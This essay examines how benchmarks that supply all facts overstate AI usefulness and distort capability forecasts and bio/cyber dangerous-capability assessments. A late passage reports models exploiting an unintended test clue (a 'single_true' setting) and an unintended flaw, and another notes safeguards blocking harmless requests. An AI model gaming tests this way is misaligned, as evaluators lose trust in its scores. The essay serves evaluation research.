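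Information gain can also serve as a reward in training. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the right answer. If a reply raises that probability from 20% to 60%, the gain is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. They also add a bonus for asking about ambiguous requests and a penalty for asking about clear ones.

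On questions about financial tables, this training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 0.80, from 0.58 for a version that had only imitated sample conversations and never asked anything. The trained model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the questions are ambiguous, so roughly three fifths of those it asked about were clear. A user with mostly clear requests might find the extra questions tiresome.

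*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) gives its model the expected information gain of each question as one input among several. The model learns when asking is worthwhile from its success at the task, which should help it avoid questions that are informative but don't improve the result.

### New domains and real people

Evidence that these gains carry over to new domains is mixed. In HiL-Bench, training on programming also improved the questions the model asked about databases, but the same simulated colleague answered both. Li and colleagues' method worked on three collections of questions, but they trained the model separately for each one. The trained model in the writing study improved much less on technology tasks (from 0.48 to 0.53) than on humanities tasks (from 0.45 to 0.71).

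DoctorAgent-RL, a model that other researchers had trained on informal online consultations, failed more clearly in Zhou and colleagues' tests. It obtained 35.1% of the relevant findings, more than twice as many as the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, but its diagnoses were slightly less accurate (35.6% against 38.8%). Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between online chats and structured hospital notes.

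None of these training studies had real people answer the trained model's questions. Simulated users differ from people in how much they reveal, so a model could learn habits that work only with simulated users. Google's AMIE, which was also trained on simulated patients, later took useful histories from real patients in Boston, but that study didn't compare it with an untrained version. The best evidence from real users comes from the study of Fitbit users, which tested instructions to ask questions rather than training.

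### Newer and larger models

Some newer models are better at seeking information without special training. GPT-5.4 ordered 56% of the relevant tests on the existing benchmark in Hsu and colleagues' study, compared with 42% for the older o3-mini. In ScienceWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol sought the missing task in 63.3% of its responses, while Qwen3-32B did so in 6.1%. GPT-6 Astra solves far more HiL-Bench tasks than Claude Opus 4.6 did, although better programming skills may account for part of the difference.

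Other comparisons show little or no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol asked for the missing task in only 5.4% of its WebShop responses, and it did worse on HiL-Bench than the older GPT-5.5. In the logic puzzles described in the first section, Qwen3-30B obtained the deciding facts half as often as the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

A larger model can also make better diagnoses without asking better questions. In the Note2Chat tests, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma obtained 31.6% of the relevant findings and the 27-billion-parameter version obtained 31.4%. But the larger version named the right disease first in 52.8% of cases, compared with 40.6% for the smaller one.

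## How the gap distorts capability forecasts

Many forecasts of AI capabilities extend a trend in test scores. But a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at finding facts, as the larger version of MedGemma did. A trend in either information-given or information-seeking scores can therefore mislead a forecaster.

### Too optimistic, then too pessimistic

Suppose a model finds the deciding fact in 30% of cases (q) and scores 0.20 when it has to guess (g). Its accuracy with the fact (s) rises from 0.50 to 0.95. Some time later it also gets much better at asking, and finds the fact in 90% of cases. The first section's formula gives these scores:

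| Stage | q | Score with facts given (s) | Score when seeking | Acquisition gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.290 | 0.210 |
| After reasoning improves | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.425 | 0.525 |
| After asking improves | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.075 |

When reasoning improves, the information-given score rises by 45 points and the seeking score by only 13.5, because the model can use its better reasoning only in the 30% of cases where it has the fact. A forecast of the model's usefulness based on the information-given score would be far too optimistic. The gap between the two scores more than doubles, although the model has not become worse at asking.

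A more cautious forecaster might instead follow the seeking score, which rises from 0.29 to 0.425 and then to 0.875. After the first rise, they might expect another of the same size, to 0.56. The information-given score would not have helped them predict the larger rise, since it stays at 0.95 throughout.

Better asking raises the seeking score more once a model reasons well. Each extra percentage point of q adds s − g points to the score, or 0.30 points at the start and 0.75 later. q can jump without a dramatic change in skill, because the model needs every fact and the chances of finding each one multiply. With four necessary facts, q rises from 30% to 90% when the chance of finding each one rises from 74% to 97.4%.

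### How METR measures long tasks

METR, the evaluation organisation, produces probably the best-known trend in AI forecasting. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent they fitted a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

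Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The horizon for 80% success is about a fifth as long.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a computer can check, and warns that they are "cleaner" than most paid work. Most of the tasks give the agent the information it needs. The agent may have to look something up, but no task requires it to work with another person.

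The human times also need careful interpretation, because the people METR timed were new to each project. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. At those ratios, a job that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take a maintainer 2 to 8 hours. Much of the difference presumably comes from facts the maintainers already knew, so a forecaster who reads a 40-hour horizon as a week of an experienced employee's work will overestimate the agent.

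### What messiness did to the trend

Kwa and colleagues knew that their tasks were tidy, so they rated the longer ones on 16 "messiness" factors. One factor is information seeking, which applies if the agent must gather something it could not know in advance, for example by probing an unfamiliar system. Others include unstated scoring criteria, a limited resource and an environment that changes by itself. The rated tasks had an average of 3.2 factors, and none had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

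Among tasks of the same length, each additional factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. If that linear trend continued, the success rate on the research paper would be 47 to 96 points lower than on the average task, but the trend was fitted to tidier tasks and may not extend that far.

Progress was no slower on messy tasks than on tidy ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 points in both the messier and the tidier half. This is the best evidence in METR's data that real work lags behind benchmarks by a fixed amount and improves at the same speed. It is weak evidence about information seeking in particular, because the messiness score adds up 16 factors and the two halves contain different tasks.

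By the same ratings, no model had succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been METR's main result, because those tasks look most like real work. But the messier tasks also tended to be longer, so messiness explains only part of the low success rate.

Transcripts show agents failing to look for information even in these tidy tasks. In one task, a file in the agent's folder explained how to use a piece of software, but agents typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after an error. In another, agents had to read a file in an unknown format. They tried one format after another, and the researchers never saw an agent run the standard command for identifying a file's format.

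Kwa and colleagues also ran one experiment that was close to a matched comparison. The agent had to find a fact in a collection of reports, and the question named the right one, the "AR report". In a harder version, the question didn't name the report and the files had meaningless names. People took 53 minutes on this version instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The report's real name was "ARA report", so when o1 was given the name, it often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly. With only about a hundred runs, the rise could be due to chance, but the failed searches show how a supplied fact can make an agent commit to one approach too early. They also show that the time people need to find something may be a poor measure of how hard the search will be for an agent.

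### The newest horizons and their critics

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), crediting The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Going from o3's 110-minute horizon to 40 hours takes about 4.5 doublings. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, that would have taken until late 2027, so the long-run trend predicted this level about a year too late.

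The update also added open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks test judgment more than information seeking, since no colleague has a missing fact that would make an evaluation useful. But they show that a week-long time horizon on checkable work doesn't carry over to work that a computer can't check.

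Statisticians have mostly questioned the size of the horizons rather than the trend. Understanding AI notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had before the update. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR note, found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35% at 50% success and raises them by up to 100% at 80% success. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that uncertainty in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

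*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in time horizons.

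None of these checks can show whether progress is slower when facts are missing, because they all reuse METR's tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tried to explain why agents find some of those tasks unexpectedly hard. It tested about 25 properties and found almost no pattern, but the properties didn't include whether the agent had to seek information.

The omission matters more as tasks get longer. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* observes that most tasks that take people more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. A self-contained one-minute task looks much like a minute of real work, but few clients could fully specify a month of work in advance.

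### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI is a series of tests built from coloured grids. In ARC-AGI-2, the model sees worked examples of how one grid turns into another, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. All the evidence for the rule is given. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that the player sees a grid and a list of available actions, but isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to complete a level, and has to find out by trying things.

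The actions used in those trials affect the score. According to *VISTA* (2026), a completed level earns full credit if the model used as many actions as people playing for the first time, a little extra if it used fewer, and less if it used more. Unfinished levels earn nothing. A model that stumbled on the rules after thousands of random moves would therefore score badly.

| Test | Earlier score | November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra |
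|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | – | 100% |

The earlier scores come from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the later ones from ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored even higher on the standard setup, at 79%.

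In March 2026, when models still scored near zero on such games, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) concluded that even systems that did well on static puzzles could not learn on their own. That was a fair description of models at the time, but a forecaster who took it for a lasting limit would have been wrong within eight months, making the second of the two errors in the formula's example. Results on the AI Security Institute's network tests changed just as abruptly.

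Scores also depend on the software around the model, which manages its memory, tools and planning. Changing this software raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points. A low score on the standard setup may therefore underestimate how well the same model could already explore.

The early failure was partly due to something other than not discovering the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026), which introduces a set of text-based discovery games, also reports results on five games outside the benchmark that imitate ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. People needed fewer steps than models in the original games, but not in the text versions. There are only five text versions, and they don't match the originals exactly, but the result suggests that models had trouble seeing the grids as well as exploring them. Nobody can say how much of the rise since March came from better exploration until the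 same models are tested on the original games with the rules provided.

A gap is also relatively easy to close on ARC-AGI-3. The only penalty for an action is lost points, the game responds at once, and a computer can check whether a level is complete. Companies can build thousands of similar games and train models on them by reinforcement learning. They can't do the same for work that depends on a client who takes a day to reply and isn't sure what she wants.

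### What a project brief does for the agent

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to paid work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures the share in which the agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which gives scores of about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

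In the Remote Labor Index, the agent works from a project brief, so somebody has already decided what the client wants and written it down. On the Upwork jobs in SWE-Clar, complete requirements raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 6% to 75%. The two sets of projects are too different to assume the same 69-point gain on the index, and real briefs may also leave things out. Nobody appears to have tested how the completeness of the briefs affects scores on the index.

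Agents completed only 2.5% of projects in 2025 even with the brief in front of them, so missing facts were probably not the main obstacle, unless the briefs were very poor. The rise to 41.3% seems to be mostly a rise in s, the success rate when agents have the information they need. If an agent started from a vague request, found out what the client wanted half the time, and never succeeded by guessing, it would complete about 21% of the same projects.

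### A fixed lag or a slower trend

Forecasters who accept that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities still have to decide how much later they expect AI to do real work. Kwa and colleagues show that the delay depends on whether the gap shortens AI's current horizon or slows the horizon's growth. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, an AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in about 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay this by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

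The rule for several missing facts suggests that the lag in horizons on incomplete jobs would stay fixed only if agents halved their rate of missed facts as quickly as METR's horizons double. Suppose a job hides one necessary fact for every four hours of work, and an agent has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It will find all the facts in a 54-hour job about half the time, so its horizon on such jobs can't exceed about 54 hours, however well it reasons. If it misses 2.5% of the facts instead of 5%, the limit doubles to about 110 hours.

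Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's performance on real work is not keeping pace with its benchmark scores. He compares data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that benchmark scores would predict for the same models. At 80% success, his figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and the predicted horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. He attributes the gap to how benchmarks select tasks, since a test that a computer must grade will favour clear-cut work over messy work.

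A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, a fixed gap of that size is a lag of only about a year and a half. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. A 12-minute horizon must double almost ten times to reach a working month, which would take about three years at METR's pace and six at half that pace.

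A few months of data from two companies can't establish the slower pace. Staff may hand over harder jobs as models improve, which would hold the internal horizon down. Some of the jobs may also be impossible, an objection Naam addresses. He also had to estimate the benchmark horizons from an index that combines many tests. The internal jobs differ from METR's in much more than missing facts, so the factor of 33 doesn't measure the acquisition gap.

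Other forecasters expect the remaining gaps to close quickly because AI now speeds up AI research. METR studied this acceleration inside Anthropic, and Cotra (2026) then concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress there was already at least twice as fast as before AI contributed much. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also moved strongly towards earlier dates for fully automated AI research. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it.

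Neither of them discusses information seeking, but their argument applies to it. Faster research should shorten the time between finding a weakness and training it away, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to near mastery in eight months. The argument is strongest for facts an agent can get by experimenting on something that responds immediately. It is weaker for facts that only a client or patient knows, because researchers can't make people respond faster, and the training studies so far have relied on simulated people. METR's staff also found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, so the models that would have to measure this weakness may not yet be good at it.

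## How the gap distorts dangerous-capability assessments

Before AI developers release a powerful model, they test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems. Many of these tests supply all the facts, so the meaning of a high score depends on who would supply them in a real attack. A trained virologist could describe a failed experiment as precisely as a test question does, but a beginner probably couldn't. A model acting alone would have to find the facts itself.

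### Four combinations of user and test

| User | Test supplies the facts | Test withholds the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Can overstate the help, because a novice may not know what to report | Closer to real use, if the simulated user knows as little as a novice |
| Expert | Closer to real use, because an expert can supply the facts | Can understate the help, because an expert would volunteer what the test withholds |

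The first section's formula shows how large these errors can be. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems when it has the deciding fact (s = 60%) and 10% when it doesn't (g = 10%). When a novice uses it, the model learns the fact in 30% of cases and so solves 25% of the problems. When an expert uses it, the model learns the fact in 90% of cases and solves 55%.

An information-given test would give a score of 60%, which is 35 points too high for the novice. An information-seeking test with a simulated user who reveals the fact in only 20% of cases would give a score of 20%, which is 35 points too low for the expert. If the developer adds safeguards at a score of 40%, the first test would trigger them even if only novices are a concern, and the second would not trigger them even if experts are a concern.

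An information-seeking test can also understate what a model could do with better instructions, as Codex's results on HiL-Bench showed. An attacker could write better instructions after the model's release, and a successor model might not need them.

### Which user each rule is about

Developers set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The rules in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Developers publish system cards to describe a model's tests and safeguards. CB stands for chemical and biological weapons.

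| Threshold | Rule | Who would supply missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | "provide meaningful assistance to 'novice' actors to create known severe threats" | A novice |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Someone with, for example, a science degree |
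| OpenAI, Critical (biology and chemistry) | "uplift an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or do all the engineering without a person | An expert, or the model itself |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that new weapons require | A well-funded team without those specialists |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or carry out new kinds of attack "given only a high level desired goal" | The model itself |

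Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets capability levels for weapons and cyberattacks. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the 2026 version added lower levels that trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind began its assessment of weapons risks from Gemini 3 Pro with scenarios in which the model could plausibly give attackers meaningful help. Unlike a test score, a scenario can specify what the attacker already knows.

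### Tests of help for novices

OpenAI used four sets of biology questions to decide whether GPT-6 Astra reached the High threshold. It compared the model's scores with experts' scores, usually the 80th percentile. Because the model refuses some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculated an upper limit by counting refusals as correct answers.

| Test | What the model receives | Experts' score | GPT-6 Astra | Refusals counted as correct |
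|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | A detailed laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | A published procedure with an error, and the result of following it | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | A question with four possible answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | An expert's own procedure with an error, and the failed outcome | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

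The rule is about novices, but these tests supply the information. Three of them also describe the laboratory problem in an expert's terms, which a novice might not be able to do.

OpenAI acknowledges some of this uncertainty. It also considered earlier laboratory trials and tests by outside experts, then decided as a precaution to treat the model as High. It noted that further laboratory trials might change this conclusion.

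Anthropic's automated tests for CB-1 have the same limitation. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology design tasks, on which Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed CB-1, so it applies the safeguards anyway.

Anthropic also had its science fellows try to plan an attack with the model's help. They found that they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that got useful answers, and the resulting plans were only marginally feasible. Across all the exercises with people, those who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Both observations suggest that novices would get less help than the automated scores imply, though they are impressions, not measurements.

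An earlier virology uplift trial did measure the difference a model makes. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with an agentic version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the model's system card. Participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Like the success rates in the laboratory trial, these scores combine every source of failure.

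Anthropic doesn't run such trials for every release. It may skip them when a model is not a major advance, reasoning that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

### Tests of help for experts

For CB-2, Anthropic wants to know whether a model can replace rare specialists. In one exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Every team had the model and someone skilled at using it. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists.

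The specialists' teams scored slightly higher than the generalists', but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The model therefore seems to have supplied much of what the generalists lacked, although specialists noticed a trade-off that was missing from its answers. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without it, so its contribution is uncertain.

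Anthropic ran similar exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2 in other fields. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but he wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed the threshold. Without that, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic applies the same standard to each new model.

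Anthropic's threshold itself may miss some of the ways a model could help experts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that the revised wording covers only the replacement of scarce experts. A model could fall below that threshold and still make an existing team of experts much more dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced attackers.

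Anthropic's reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 include the model's weak original ideas, its poor strategic judgment and its mistakes that only people with significant expertise would catch. Those weaknesses matter if the model has to replace experts, but a team that already has experts could correct many of the mistakes.

In OpenAI's four tests for the Critical biology threshold, the model is given data and has to make predictions from it. In one, it receives laboratory measurements for about half of a set of altered proteins and predicts the measurements for the rest. GPT-6 Astra stayed below the threshold on all four. These tests suit the part of the threshold's definition about experts, who could supply such data, but they don't measure whether a model could collect the data without help.

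*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer, exploratory test that comes closer. GPT-6.2 Astra worked alone in a simulated laboratory, where it had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check its first results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the tests that inform thresholds under separate headings from "additional informational assessments", so readers can at least see which results count towards the decision.

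### Tests of attacks without human help

In cybersecurity, OpenAI tests models both with and without a description of the flaw. ExploitBench gives the model a description of a known flaw and the code that fixed it. ExploitGym provides a description and an input that triggers the flaw. In SEC-bench Pro, the model has to find flaws in the engines that run JavaScript in web browsers. In Sandbox Bench, it has to find and exploit flaws in other software, nearly all of them previously unknown.

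This combination of tests fits a rule about autonomous action better than the biology questions fit a rule about novices. But the tests use different software and scoring rules, so subtracting one score from another would not give an acquisition gap. OpenAI also had experts test the model on well-protected browsers and operating systems before it concluded that GPT-6 Astra was Critical.

The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks also test information-seeking. A setup error gave the models extra access on Zero Energy, which acted as an accidental hint. The institute could measure how much this helped by running the same models with and without the extra access.

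### Whether a high score is enough

Anthropic added stronger safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 because better test scores meant the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model could really help people with basic science training. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. On this view, a developer does not need proof that a model helps attackers before adding safeguards.

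The evidence in earlier sections strongly supports this view. A missing fact is a weak barrier, because an attacker can find someone who knows it or learn what to photograph. The barrier can also disappear between model releases. GPT-4 could exploit almost no flaws without descriptions of them, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy without one.

Realistic trials are also slow. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, and the results came out about six months later. In the outside assessment described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model. A developer would have to delay a release by months to wait for a trial like Hong's, or release the model without knowing the results.

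The opposing view is that a score on a test that supplies the information isn't a valid measure of danger unless evidence from realistic use supports it. The best support for this view is the laboratory trial, in which novices with models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without them, despite the models' high scores on virology questions. Anthropic also doubts some of its own tests, and plans to drop one DNA-design test because it is increasingly unsure that a good score means the design would work.

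Once every new model passes a test, developers also can no longer use the score to decide which models need more protection. OpenAI thinks two of its four novice-related tests may have reached this point. Unnecessary safeguards block legitimate work. Anthropic expects its cyber safeguards for Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless requests.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it tested models from mid-2025. Its failure to find uplift is therefore weak evidence that a model from late 2026 is safe. A high score on questions is also weak evidence that the model is dangerous in a novice's hands.

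Much of the disagreement depends on what the developer is deciding. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent an expected harm of 100 units if the model helps novices. The safeguard is worth having if the chance that the model helps them is above 1%. A realistic trial that lowered the estimated chance from 40% to 10% would not change the decision, so its result would have no value for that decision, in the sense used in the first section.

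A measure with a downside of 20 units, such as denying the model to every biologist, is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%, so the same trial would reverse the developer's decision. Strong information-given scores can therefore justify safeguards with small downsides, but restrictions with large downsides need better evidence. Nobody knows the real figures, and Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is so little data.

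Two-stage thresholds fit this reasoning. A high score on tests that supply the information could trigger simple safeguards and further tests, whose results could inform more burdensome decisions. Google DeepMind's early levels would allow this. Its cyber assessments already separate an alert threshold, which serves as a warning, from the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only the alert threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

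### What a more informative report would contain

A developer could report a model's scores on the same tasks with the facts given and with the facts withheld, along with the guessing baseline. It could also report the score at each hint level and who could supply each hint. Here is an example with invented scores, using the failed loaf of bread from the previous section. Each level includes the hints above it.

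| Hint level | What the model receives | Who could supply it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The bread came out heavy | Any beginner | 10% |
| 1 | The dough never rose | A beginner, if asked | 35% |
| 2 | The yeast was two years old | A beginner who checks the packet | 85% |
| 3 | Old yeast loses its strength | An experienced baker | 95% |

Suppose the model scores 60% when it starts from level 0 and can question a beginner. The guessing baseline is 10% and the acquisition gap is 35 points. A beginner could have supplied everything up to level 2, so better questions could recover 25 of those points, while the other 10 require an expert.

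For a dangerous task, that pattern would be a reason to protect against novices now, because the next model might ask better questions. If the score stayed at 35% until level 3, novices would be a smaller concern and experts a larger one. A reader could not tell which situation applied from a report that gave only the 95% or only the 60%.

Developers could adapt tests they already have. In TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI could remove one deciding observation from each question and give it to a simulated user. It could then test the model with the full question, with the shortened question alone, and with the shortened question and a chance to ask the simulated user. With 156 questions, each score would have a margin of error of up to about eight percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large gap. For a smaller set of the questions, real novices could take the simulated user's place,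 to check whether it reveals too much.

OpenAI also has a biology test that provides information in stages. The model predicts how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve, first from one day of data, then from two, and so on. OpenAI reports one overall score, but the scores at each stage would show how much the additional data helped.

A report should also record any facts a model got in ways the testers did not intend. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw the testers had described, then recalled a different flaw from its training and used it to take control of the program. In a protein test, OpenAI didn't tell models how many of five candidates were correct, but some versions in training worked it out from a setting whose name contained "single_true". If nobody notices such clues, a test can appear to measure how well a model seeks information when the model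 already had the answer.

If a developer publishes every hint, attackers could learn what they are missing. The developer can avoid this by publishing the scores, describing the kind of person who could supply each hint, and showing the hints only to outside assessors. OpenAI already does something similar with Sandbox Bench. It withholds the names of the affected programs while it reports the flaws to their maintainers.
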